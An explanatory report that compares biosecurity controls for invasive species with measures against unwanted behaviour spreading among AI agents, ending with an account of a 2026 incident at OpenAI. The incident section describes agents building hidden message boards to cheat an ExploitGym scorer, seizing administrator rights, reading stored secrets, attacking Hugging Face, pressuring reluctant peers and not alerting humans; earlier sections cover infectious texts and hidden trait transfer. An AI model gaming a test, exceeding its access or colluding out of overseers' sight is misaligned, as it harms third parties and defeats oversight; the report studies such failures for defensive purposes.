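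The main US interception database has over 2.5 million records, but Haack and colleagues couldn't use it to judge ISPM 15. It omits inspections that found nothing, and its inspectors choose suspicious-looking cargo and may stop after the first pest. The random programme avoids these faults, but its rates still include only the insects that inspectors find. Someone would have to search again through goods that had already passed to learn how many were missed, and Haack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can currently estimate this for wooden packaging. The rates in the first table are therefore minimums, and if inspectors have become better at finding borers, the treatment has worked better than the table suggests.

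### How much a sample can show

Inspectors usually look at only part of a consignment. Suppose a share *p* of the items is infested, and an inspector who looks at an infested item notices the pest with probability *s*. Each item chosen at random then leads to a find with probability *ps*. The chance of finding at least one infested item among *n* is

1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

Inspectors often check 600 items. If one fruit in 200 is infested (*p* = 0.005) and they never miss a pest (*s* = 1), they have a 95% chance of finding at least one infested fruit, the figure the Australian Department of Agriculture gives. If they miss half of the infested fruit they check, the chance drops to 78%, and they would need to check about 1,200 fruit to get back to 95%.

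The IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016) warns inspectors not to assume perfect detection. Greenlife Industry Australia (2015), which represents plant nurseries, recommends assuming that inspectors notice only half of infested plants, though it thinks they probably do better. It also recommends inspecting 600 plants, but aims to detect infestations of 1% rather than 0.5%. The doubled infestation rate offsets the halved detection rate, so the chance of finding at least one infested plant is again 95%.

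A clean sample can't prove that a shipment is free of pests. In a shipment of 100,000 fruit, an infestation of 0.5% means 500 infested fruit, and one such shipment in 20 will pass even if the inspectors never miss a pest they look at. The formula also assumes that they choose items at random. If the pests are all in a few boxes and the inspectors open only some of the boxes, they are less likely to find any. If the infection has no visible signs, *s* is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

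### Why halving arrivals may change little

Suppose each arrival has a small chance *q* of founding a population, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *N* arrivals succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

The table shows what happens to a species with 10,000 arrivals and a one in 1,000 chance for each.

| Arrivals stopped | Arrivals left | Chance of establishment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |
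| 28% (the rate at which plant inspectors caught infested shipments) | 7,200 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 99% | 100 | 10% |

Halving the arrivals of this species does little except delay its first success. If the 10,000 arrivals are spread over a year, the first success takes about five weeks on average. Halving the arrivals increases that to ten weeks, and cutting them by 99% increases it to ten years.

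Halving arrivals does more against a species that seldom arrives. With 100 arrivals, the chance of establishment is about 10%, and halving the arrivals cuts it to about 5%. A busy pathway carries many common species and many rare ones, so a treatment that stops half the arrivals will do little against the most common species but will keep out a fair number of the rest.

Leung, Springborn and colleagues (2014), in *Pathway-level risk analysis*, estimated how much ISPM 15 prevents. They assumed that the rule cuts arrivals by 52% and that arrivals otherwise grow with imports. In their model, it prevents a third of the establishments of wood-boring insects expected by 2050 (105 of 314). Treating the initial stock of pallets costs $437 million, far more than the $34 million of damage an average new pest does in a year. But that damage recurs every year, and the model puts the net benefit by 2050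 at $11.9 billion.

That estimate is fragile. The 52% is the highest of the four figures from the early data, and the later data suggest about 36%. If arrivals grow at a fixed rate instead of with imports, the model shows a net loss. Even in the more favourable version, the rule paid for itself in only 53% of simulations once Leung and colleagues allowed for all their uncertainties. They describe the rule as a form of insurance, which seems right. The rule may well be worth its cost, but the $11.9 billion shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

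The formula also ignores the Allee effect. If insects need to find mates, a thousand in one container are far more likely to establish a population than one in each of a thousand containers. A treatment that leaves two survivors in each container could then prevent establishment much more often than the formula implies.

### Treating the routes between AI systems

AI developers can also treat a route or inspect what travels along it. The table lists possible counterparts for training data, agents' shared storage, and the online markets where people publish models and add-ons. An add-on is a package of code or instructions that gives an agent a new ability.

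| Route | Treatment | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out all text written by closely related models | Search the text for signs of an unwanted trait |
| Shared storage and messages | Separate the agents' networks, erase workspaces between tasks, lock soul files | Scan files and messages for infectious text |
| Add-on markets | Run every add-on without network access and with few permissions | Scan its code and instructions for known attacks |
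| Model repositories | Accept only file formats that can't run code when opened | Scan the files, then test how the model behaves |

Several experiments described earlier tested treatments, though the papers don't use that word. When Wu and colleagues switched off the network between two supposedly separate environments, they closed the hidden channel to all content. The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues put in agents' soul files stopped nearly all spread. Nief and colleagues found that hidden traits no longer passed to a student model when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones.

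These results look better than those for wooden packaging, but they come from laboratories. ISPM 15 also had good laboratory evidence, but then it had to work in thousands of kilns whose operators were under pressure to fill orders. Treatment has drawbacks for AI too. An agent without network access can't download the software it needs, and training all of a model's weights takes more computing power than training an addition to them.

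The "empty" ballast tanks suggest that an AI treatment is likely to miss places that are supposed to hold nothing. A developer may regard an agent as clean once its context is gone, even though its memory file remains. Clearing a shared workspace may leave copies in a package store, such as the one OpenAI's agents used in the 2026 incident. A reset rule needs to cover everything an agent can write to and a later agent can read.

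It also helps if the treatment is as easy to check as salt in a tank. Any developer could repeat Wu and colleagues' test every day by leaving a message in one environment and trying to read it from another. A digital signature on an add-on is more like the stamp on a pallet. It can confirm who published the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is safe.

### What filters and scanners can find

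Software can read everything, so AI developers rarely have to rely on samples. Papadopoulos and colleagues could search every post in their Moltbook data, where roughly one in 700 was an attempt to spread a mind virus. Someone who read 600 random posts would have had only a 58% chance of seeing an attempt, assuming they recognised any they read. With a full search, the main uncertainty is *s*, the chance that the scanner recognises an attempt when it reads one.

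The value of *s* can be close to 1 for a visible trait and close to 0 for a hidden one. OpenAI could search its training data for goblins and find them, but nobody knew to search until the habit had spread. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the preference for owls passed through a filter that removed everything but numbers.

A better word filter wouldn't have helped, because the answers contained no telltale words. The trait seems to lie in slight patterns across many answers, and whether these patterns have any effect depends largely on which model trains on them. Inspecting the numbers alone therefore can't establish whether they will pass on the trait. Similarly, scanning a model file for malicious code may show that the file is safe to open, but it doesn't detect habits stored in the weights.

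Developers can check training data for hidden traits in two ways without reading it. They can trace where the data came from and treat text from related models as suspect, much as border inspectors pay more attention to cargo from certain countries. They can also train a copy of the model on the data at low cost and test how it behaves, as a quarantine station grows a plant to see whether it falls ill. The second method finds only what the testers think to look for, and it can miss a trait that appears only under certain prompts.

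If a scanner for visible text misses an infectious text, it will probably miss every identical copy, whereas a border inspector who overlooks one beetle may well notice the next. Suppose a scanner recognises 90% of infectious texts. Each text then has a 10% chance of getting through, and if it does, so do all its copies. If 20 different texts are in circulation and the scanner's misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets through is 88%. Using two scanners that work in different ways would therefore help more than running the same one twice.

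The number of bad add-ons a market has blocked is a poor measure of leakage. To estimate leakage, its staff could plant harmless copies of known attacks and count how many the scanner stops, but this would measure *s* only for attacks they already know about. They should also take a random sample of the add-ons that passed and examine them much more thoroughly, as American inspectors did with live plants. The sample would have to be large if bad add-ons are rare. If one in 1,000 were bad, even a perfect examination of 600 add-ons would have only a 45% chance of finding any.

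Who can impose a treatment depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems run by one organisation, platforms where several organisations follow common rules, and the open internet, which no single authority controls. A company can immediately lock the soul files of all its own agents, but on a shared platform it relies on the other members to lock theirs, much as importing countries rely on foreign kilns under ISPM 15. Checking would be easier for the platform's operator than for a port inspector looking at a stamped pallet, because the operator could test whether a soul file was locked by trying to edit it.

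## When does finding an invasion early lead to its removal?

Every pathway control lets some pests through, so biosecurity agencies also search for new populations and try to remove them while they are small. They call this early detection and rapid response. Finding a population early doesn't help if no one then acts on it. For example, biologists first saw the seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* in the Mediterranean in 1984, when it covered about one square metre of seabed, and by 2009 it had reached seven countries.

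### From first sighting to all-clear

A full response has six steps: surveillance, identification, delimitation (finding the full extent of the infestation), a decision, removal, and monitoring until officials can declare the species gone. Darwin, Australia, went through all six in 1999, after divers found a foreign mussel in one of its marinas. Bax and colleagues describe the response in *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, 2002), a collection of papers on eradication.

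On 27 March, divers on a routine survey for foreign species found up to 23,650 black-striped mussels per square metre in Cullen Bay Marina. The same divers had seen none there six months earlier, so the government knew the invasion was recent. It also knew it had to hurry, because these mussels can breed when they are a month old.

Scientists could identify the mussel's genus but not its species. They knew that a close relative, the zebra mussel, had clogged water pipes across the United States, and that similar mussels had done damage in south-east Asia. The government, which had a A$40 million pearl fishery to protect, acted on this evidence although nobody had measured any harm in Darwin.

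To find out how far the mussels had spread, 28 divers searched the marinas, the harbour and places as far away as Gove. They found mussels in two marinas and on a yacht in a third. Boats were a bigger problem, because 197 had left the three marinas while the mussels might have been breeding. Boats could leave only through lock gates, where the operators recorded them. Of the 197, 57 were trawlers that had joined a fishing fleet, which would later scatter to ports across northern Australia. Officials ordered the fleet to stay at sea until divers had checked all 57.

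The decision took four days. Existing law didn't clearly allow officials to quarantine private marinas and boats, so the cabinet held a special meeting to change the law, and the marinas closed on 31 March or 1 April.

The team began with chlorine, the usual treatment for zebra mussels, but three days after the first dose only 38% of the mussels in test cages had died. Meanwhile, they had tried copper sulphate in the smallest marina, and within three days it had killed every mussel the divers could find. They then added it to the other two marinas, and three days later all the caged mussels were dead.

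On 12 April divers found no live mussels at their checkpoints in Cullen Bay, and officials let some boats leave. Monitoring revealed the mistake four days later, when somebody found live mussels on a boat that had come out of the marina. Officials closed the marinas again, and divers sorted through several hundred thousand dead mussels and found two live ones. After another treatment and 12 months without a find, the government considered the mussel eradicated. The response had involved more than 280 people and cost over A$2.2 million, not counting their pay.

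The Northern Territory Government's *Aquatic pest eradications* calls this the world's first eradication of an established marine pest population. The mussel has since returned to Darwin several times on hulls and in yachts' plumbing, but according to NIMPIS, Australia's marine pest database, it has not established itself again. The government still surveys the harbour every year, and its report for 2025 lists no new introduced pests.

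### How often removal succeeds

The best-known figures on infestation size come from another paper in *Turning the Tide*, by Rejmánek and Pitcairn. They examined 53 infestations of 18 weeds that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The department counted an infestation as eradicated once the weed had been absent for three years.

| Area when found | Eradicated | Still under way | Share eradicated | Mean work hours, eradicated | Mean work hours, under way |
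|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 87% | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1–1 hectares | 3 | 4 | 43% | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1–100 hectares | 5 | 9 | 36% | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101–1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | 23% | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | 0% | – | 42,751 |

At the study's rate of $96 per work hour, a successful eradication cost an average of about $6,000 in the smallest size class and $177,000 in the 101–1,000 hectare class. The campaigns against the largest infestations had cost about $4 million each and were still unfinished.

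Even the 23% makes removal look easier than it is, because the areas in the table are gross areas, which include the empty ground between plants. In each of the three successes above 100 hectares, crews had to treat less than one hectare. These were small infestations spread thinly over a large area, so they are weak evidence about the chance of clearing 500 hectares of dense weeds.

The largest infestations may also have lasted because they received too little work for their size. Campaigns still under way received 792 hours per hectare in the 0.1–1 hectare class but only 16 in the largest. Rejmánek and Pitcairn think that more effort could clear even infestations larger than 1,000 hectares, but doubt that anybody would pay for it. Applying the 103 hours per hectare that worked in the middle size class to 1,000 hectares would cost about $10 million.

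In *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) tested four popular explanations of success using data on 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases in 26 countries. Of these campaigns, 49% had succeeded. Local campaigns succeeded more often than regional or national ones, though 32% of the national ones succeeded. Success did not clearly depend on the other three factors, which were how quickly the authorities reacted, how much they knew about the species, and whether the infestation was on an island.

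The surprising result for speed probably reflects how speed was measured. Pluess and colleagues wanted to count the months from a pest's arrival to the start of the campaign, but counted from the first record where nobody knew the arrival date. A campaign could therefore count as fast even if the pest had spread unnoticed for a decade. Most authorities also reacted within a year, which left few slow campaigns for comparison. A later analysis of 173 campaigns by an overlapping team, *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012), did find that reaction time mattered. So "early" is most useful when it means that the infestation is still small, and reacting quickly to a late discovery is a poor substitute for finding the pest at that stage.

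The largest of these studies, *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013), covers 672 campaigns against insects and their relatives in 91 countries. Of the 505 with a known outcome, 395 (78%) succeeded. The 49% reported by Pluess and colleagues is lower partly because they counted unfinished campaigns as failures. Counting the same way would lower the 78% to 59%.

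They also found that the size of the area mattered less than how easy the pest was to detect. Each tenfold increase in area divided the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.3. A campaign with an 80% chance of success over one square kilometre would have about a 65% chance over 1,000. Low detectability divided the odds by 8.1, which would cut an 80% chance to 33%. Fruit flies and moths, which agencies can lure into scented traps, were relatively easy to eradicate. Insects that live under bark or inside wood were the hardest.

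Two species, the spongy moth and the Mediterranean fruit fly, may have heavily influenced these results. Good traps exist for both, and together they account for almost a fifth of the campaigns. When Tobin and colleagues left them out, how people had found the pest no longer predicted success, although the pest's detectability still did.

Cost rose more slowly than area. In the 141 campaigns with usable figures, clearing ten times the area cost about 2.6 times as much. A campaign cost roughly $0.6 million for one square kilometre and $3.8 million for 100, in 2005 dollars. Failed campaigns cost about as much as successful ones over the same area.

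The 88% success rate mentioned earlier comes from an assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. It is the highest of the global figures, but it covers only campaigns against vertebrates, such as rats and goats, on 998 islands. Rats on a small island are close to an ideal target because they have no seeds or eggs that can lie dormant, and the sea keeps other rats out. In the Galápagos Islands, only four of 30 projects against plants succeeded.

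| Source | Targets | Campaigns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPBES | Vertebrates on islands | 1,550 | 88% |
| Tobin and colleagues | Insects and relatives | 505 with known outcome | 78% |
| Pluess and colleagues | Invertebrates, plants and plant diseases | 136 | 49% |
| Rejmánek and Pitcairn | Californian weeds | 53 | 45% |
| Galápagos projects | Plants | 30 | 13% |

The table includes no established pests on continents. Bomford and O'Brien reviewed the record in the 1990s in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* and found that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest animal from any continent, despite numerous attempts.

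### Campaigns missing from the records

Agencies don't like to publicise failure, and Tobin and colleagues think their data almost certainly contain too many successes. If only half of all failures were reported, the true success rate would be 64% instead of 78%. But the ecologist Daniel Simberloff, whom Pluess and colleagues cite, argues that successes go unnoticed while failures become notorious. Both could be right, since a two-day job that removes a patch of weeds may go unreported, and so may a five-year campaign that ran out of money.

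These datasets also leave out infestations that nobody tried to remove, which is a bigger gap. Agencies usually don't attempt to remove a pest that seems too widespread or too hard to find, so the large infestations in the datasets are probably the more promising ones. An agency that attempted every large infestation would succeed less often than the published rates suggest.

The rates for small infestations have a different fault. They count a campaign as a success even if the population would have died out anyway because of the Allee effect, as some small populations do. The 87% for the smallest Californian infestations therefore overstates what the crews achieved. The size of the overstatement is unknown, because nobody has left a random half of new infestations untreated to see how many would disappear.

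In all three of the larger comparisons, attempts to remove an invasion failed more often when it was larger. The comparisons differ in their species and methods, so the effect is probably real. Their percentages are much less reliable as forecasts for a new case.

### Why some early finds failed

The seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* invaded two regions, and only one got rid of it. In the Mediterranean, the patch biologists saw below Monaco's Oceanographic Museum in 1984 had grown to more than a hectare by 1989, according to the California Water Boards' *Killer Algae*. By the end of 2000 it had colonised about 131 square kilometres in six countries. Alexandre Meinesz, a marine biologist who studied the invasion, told Times Higher Education (*Green menace in a sea of red tape*) that several laboratories had looked for ways to remove it, but without an overall strategy, so the seaweed grew back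 where they cleared it. He also blamed the delay between the scientists' warnings and officials' agreement to act.

In California, divers found the seaweed in a lagoon near San Diego on 12 June 2000, and it was soon found in Huntington Harbour too. The United States had listed it as a noxious weed the year before because of its record in the Mediterranean. Anderson, in *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia*, writes that the listing made it much easier to agree on eradication. Divers killed the seaweed with chlorine and found the last piece in the lagoon in September 2002, but they kept searching, and officials waited until July 2006 to announce success. The California Water Boards put the total cost at $7 million. Merkel & Associates, consultants on the project, report that spending at the lagoon fell from $1.1 million in the first year to $0.6 million in the third, when nearly all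 of the money was spent on searching.

This comparison is nearly a natural experiment, except that California had an easier job as well as acting faster, because a lagoon and a harbour are more enclosed than the coast of Monaco. Still, the Mediterranean patch covered only about a hectare five years after its discovery, so there was probably time to try removing it. California has also had to keep watching for new invasions. Divers found another species of *Caulerpa* in Newport Bay in 2021, and the team that had dealt with the first invasion, SCCAT (2021), drew up a new eradication plan.

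The northern giant hornet, an Asian species that can wipe out a honeybee colony in hours, appeared in Washington State in December 2019, when a resident near the Canadian border reported a dead one. In October 2020 state entomologists caught a live hornet, tied a radio tag to it and followed it to a nest in a tree. The nest held nearly 200 queens, many of which would soon have left to start their own nests. The team destroyed three more nests in 2021. After three years of trapping without a confirmed find, state and federal officials declared the hornet eradicated in December 2024.

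The emerald ash borer probably reached Michigan in the early 1990s, but nobody identified it until 2002, when people were investigating why ash trees around Detroit were dying. The larvae feed under the bark, and a tree can look healthy for years after it is infested. There was no good trap, and Western entomologists knew almost nothing about the beetle. As a result, officials failed to establish how far it had spread. In 2004 Canadian officials felled the ash trees in a strip of Ontario about ten kilometres wide, but the beetle was already on the other side. The United States ended its federal quarantine in 2021, by which time the beetle had killed tens of millions of trees.

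| Invasion | Extent when found | Known harm elsewhere | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mussel, Darwin | Two marinas | Yes, mainly from a relative | Within days | Removed |
| *Caulerpa*, California | A lagoon and a harbour | Yes | Within weeks | Removed |
| *Caulerpa*, Mediterranean | About 1 m² | No | Years of uncoordinated attempts | Spread to seven countries |
| Giant hornet, Washington | A few nests | Yes | Within months | Removed |
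| Ash borer, Michigan | Much of the Detroit area | Hardly any | Quick, but about ten years after arrival | Spread across half the continent |

In all three successes, officials acted before anyone had measured serious local harm, because of the harm the species or a relative had done elsewhere. The ash borer was discovered only through the damage it did, and by then it was too widespread to remove. Five famous cases can't prove that early action was decisive, since the successful teams also had enclosed sites or nests they could track. But they do show that waiting for proof of local harm can let a species spread too far to remove.

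Acting early also appears much cheaper than living with the pest. The Australian Department of Agriculture modelled a new mussel invasion at another wharf in Darwin. It estimated that over ten years, eradication would cost about A$42 million, while confining the mussel to the port would cost A$273 million.

### When to stop looking

Because no search can prove that a species has gone, managers need a stopping rule for how many searches without a find are enough. Under international practice, they can usually declare a pest eradicated if suitable surveillance finds none for two or three of its generations. This works reasonably well for insects that complete a generation every year and are easy to trap.

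California's rule of declaring eradication after three years without a find could easily lead to a false declaration for plants, because their living seeds can remain in the soil for years as a seed bank. If 70% of buried seeds survive each year, about a third are still alive after three years, and a dry spell may keep them from sprouting until the search has ended. Bitterweed, an American weed that infested a little over 50 hectares in Queensland, took 39 years to eradicate.

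*Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (2011) presents a way to predict how long a campaign will take from the maximum life of the seeds, the infested area and yearly records of where the weed has reappeared. An agency can use the estimate to see, before it starts, whether it will need decades of funding.

Regan and colleagues, in *Optimal eradication* (2006), treat stopping as an economic decision. They argue that managers shouldn't aim for a fixed level of confidence, such as 95%, but should stop when another survey would cost more than it is expected to save. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose each clean survey multiplies the chance that the weed is still there by *r*, starting from near certainty. After *n* clean surveys the chance is *r*^*n*, and one more would reduce it by *r*^*n* × (1 − *r*). If a survey costs *C* and a false declaration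 would cost *E*, the next survey is worthwhile as long as

*r*^*n* × (1 − *r*) × *E* > *C*.

*r* is low for a conspicuous plant with short-lived seeds, because a clean survey is good evidence that the plant has gone. It is high for a plant that is hard to spot or has long-lived seeds. The table shows how many clean surveys managers should complete before they stop.

| Cost of a false declaration | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
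|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the cost of a survey | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 1,000 times the cost of a survey | 3 | 9 | 24 |

If the mistake costs ten times as much, one more survey is needed when *r* is 0.1, and ten more when *r* is 0.8. Better detection therefore saves the most surveys where a mistake would be expensive. Regan and colleagues applied their fuller method to bitterweed and found that Queensland had, if anything, stopped later than it needed to.

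AI systems also have hidden stores, including memory files that no agent has opened for weeks, backups, and saved training data from withdrawn models. It would be better to count cycles in which every agent has restarted and loaded everything it has stored than to wait for a month without signs of the behaviour. An agent that doesn't restart won't read its old files. Even after such cycles, a clean test is weak evidence. The 180 answers without owls in the experiment described earlier are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7%.

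### Conditions for eradication

Clout and Veitch set out standard conditions for eradication in *Turning the Tide*, based on earlier work by Bomford and O'Brien. The list below adds delimitation and detection to these, because both were important in the cases above.

- **The team has found the whole infestation.** Its boundary has stopped moving outwards as the search widens.
- **The team can reach every individual that could reproduce.** This includes seeds, eggs and stowaways on boats.
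- **Removal is faster than reproduction, even when few individuals are left.** Panetta and Timmins, in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, stress that this must hold at every density, because the last survivors are the hardest to find.
- **Searchers can detect the species when it is rare.** Otherwise they can't finish the job or know that they have finished.
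- **New arrivals can't restart the population.** Somebody has closed the pathway or inspects what comes through it.
- **One body has the legal power and the money to continue until the end.** The budget covers the years of searching after the last find.
- **The people affected will cooperate.** In Darwin, boat owners had to put up with closed marinas over Easter.
- **Eradication is worth more than long-term control.** The comparison includes the chance that eradication fails.

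The ash borer case did not meet the first four conditions. The Mediterranean campaign's first failure was on the sixth, because no single body took charge while the patch was small. Darwin met nearly all the conditions, but it barely met the one on new arrivals, because foreign boats still bring the mussel and officials have to inspect the boats.

A company that finds an unwanted behaviour among its own agents starts with some advantages on this list. It has the legal power to act, and it can pause every agent at once, which is impossible with beetles. The pause stops the behaviour from spreading while staff look for it. The company is more likely to have trouble finding the whole infestation and every hidden copy, especially if agents have been using a channel that nobody was watching, as OpenAI's did in 2026. If the behaviour has also reached other companies' agents or public text, it can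 return even after the company has cleaned its own systems completely.

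## How well did detection and response work when cheating spread among OpenAI's agents?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI set up unauthorised message boards, used them to look for ways to cheat on a test, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff saw signs of the first board in May and again in June. They wiped it in July, but agents built another within three days. The attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew about it.

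Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's own technical report covers the whole period. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the week of the attack in detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

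### From one note to 1,200 agents

OpenAI's agents installed software from an internal package store, so that they wouldn't need direct access to the internet. But they could also write to the store, and they shared a login. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. From the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own.

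| Date (2026) | Event | Days since first note |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note | 0 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the board and reaching the internet | 14 |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the board, but they let the run continue | 46 |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the store offline | 54 |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt store | 56 |
| 8 July | Agents build a new board | 57 |
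| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | 62 |
| 19 July | An alert leads to containment | 68 |

The first board helped agents reach the internet in May, and in late June the agents gained administrator rights over the store. Their traffic crashed the store on 4 July, which led to the first clean-up.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent is told of a flaw in a program and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. About 20 hours after the first of these agents started, some were already passing messages through the rebuilt store. The main board began that evening, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted on it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had used it by the end of 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages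 and files. They estimate that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 were probably no more than 6% of the agents OpenAI had launched.

The attack peaked on 11 July. At about 01:30 UTC the next day, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's response therefore played no deliberate part in ending the attack.

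### Why agents joined

The cheating seems to have started with impossible tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

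Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They didn't submit it right away, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had got the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier.

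Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 25 had received an assignment from another agent. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail.

Agents showed much more regard for their peers in their other work on the board. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make their runs fail. Recruiters pressured the reluctant ones. One told an agent that its run was already spoiled, but that the result of the experiment would save hundreds of others. Most of these agents were looking for a general way to fool the scorer, so they had a reason to cooperate besides any altruism.

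Most of the agents that the investigators checked recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One noted this, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited what they did, and at least one refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, while others reported their concerns to the board instead. These agents did not inform on one another by default, so Chassang's proposal to use ordinary agents as informants would need special training and an obvious place to report.

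Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Participation climbed from about 20% after an agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's data. These weren't typical agents. They had already found an unauthorised board and stayed, mostly because they were looking for a way to cheat, and nearly all ran on the same model. Some took part in the attack only briefly. The 90% is a good estimate of how quickly a group like this can change direction, but not of how a randomly chosen agent would behave.

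Copying is also hard to distinguish from independent invention, since similar agents with the same problem may have the same idea. In the best-documented example, which was harmless, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody ever left a message in it. About five hours later another agent invented the mailbox again, apparently without knowing of the first, and this one received replies. The next day an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention, which the investigators regard as the earliest clear case of copying. By 13 July the board held over 19,000 mailbox messages. Species often follow the same pattern, failing when first introduced and establishing themselves after a later introduction.

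### How OpenAI did at each step

OpenAI responded twice, and the table compares the two attempts using the six steps of a biosecurity response.

| Step | First response (5–7 July) | Second response (from 19 July) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Alert after the store crashed, 54 days after the first note | Alert about unusual use of credentials, 11 days after the second board began |
| Identification | Staff found a break-in, but leaders missed the importance of the board | Staff linked the activity to the Hugging Face attack within a day |
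| Delimitation | None for the board itself | Staff found 311 repositories (sections of the store) in use for messages, and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Decision | Resume evaluations after two days | Begin stopping the runs within six hours |
| Removal | Wipe the store, but keep using the models | Withdraw the store, shut the models down and lock their weights away |
| Monitoring | Nobody noticed the new board for 11 days | Software reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff |

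Surveillance had the same weakness as in the ash borer case, where people noticed the dying trees before they noticed the beetle. The alert on 27 June was about agents probing the network, the one on 5 July followed a crash, and the one on 19 July was about credentials. None of these alerts was triggered by agents talking to one another. Only the internal team noticed that directly, in late May, two weeks after the first note. If OpenAI had acted on the team's observation, it would have started 54 days before the response that finally worked.

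The team's observation did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), states that the leaders who handled the July breach didn't know how important the board was. Yet the staff who investigated the June alert had identified the store as an improvised message board. Parts of the company had therefore recognised the behaviour twice before anyone decided what to do about the behaviour itself. In Darwin, by contrast, the divers' discovery reached the cabinet within four days.

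The decision on 27 June looks like the worst mistake, but the staff on duty had some excuse. They were watching a hacking test, in which most alarms about hacking are presumably harmless. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts were false alarms, so we can't tell how unusual this one was. Still, a pause would have caused little disruption. When OpenAI halted evaluations in July, they resumed within about two days. Stopping the run would therefore have made sense even if there was only a small chance that the alert was serious.

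Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI was still training the model that later drove the attack, and agents had been using the board during training. A pause would have helped most if it had led somebody to ask how many other runs were affected.

The second response was much better, though still slow compared with how quickly the agents acted. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. Five and a half hours would be a very fast response to an invasive mussel, but 53 agents had joined the second board in its first three hours.

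Delimitation (finding everything that needed to be shut down) also took longer than removal. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the affected family of models by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July.

### Why the behaviour came back

Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's assurance that the first clean-up left none of the old messages in the rebuilt store. Staff also removed the shared login from new work and blocked the known ways of abusing the store. This work was meant to fix a security breach, and OpenAI describes the loss of the agents' message board as a side effect. The new restrictions didn't stop agents from leaving messages in folder names, which they then did.

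OpenAI established that these agents ran on a model it had trained while the first board existed. It also found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Agents had sometimes earned rewards after using tools in ways OpenAI hadn't intended.

It infers from this that training probably made the idea of a message board come to mind more easily. It also believes that the habit grew out of legitimate teamwork training, in which agents earn rewards for cooperating through an approved tool. Both inferences are plausible. If they are right, wiping the store was like clearing weeds but leaving their seeds in the soil, because the behaviour was also in the weights of a model that OpenAI kept using.

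Alternatively, the same conditions may have produced the same invention twice. The agent that wrote the first note in May had no earlier board in that store to learn from. The founder of the main July board experimented with folders for about seven hours before it realised that other agents could read the folder names, which looks more like discovery than a well-practised habit. Agents with impossible tasks and a shared store might have built a board whatever their training.

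OpenAI could test these explanations by giving the same tasks and an empty store to two versions of the model, one saved before 12 May and one after, and counting how often each builds a board. A large difference would suggest that the experience had changed the weights. If there was little difference, removing the impossible tasks and the shared store would matter more. The investigators didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, so no one outside OpenAI has checked its inference.

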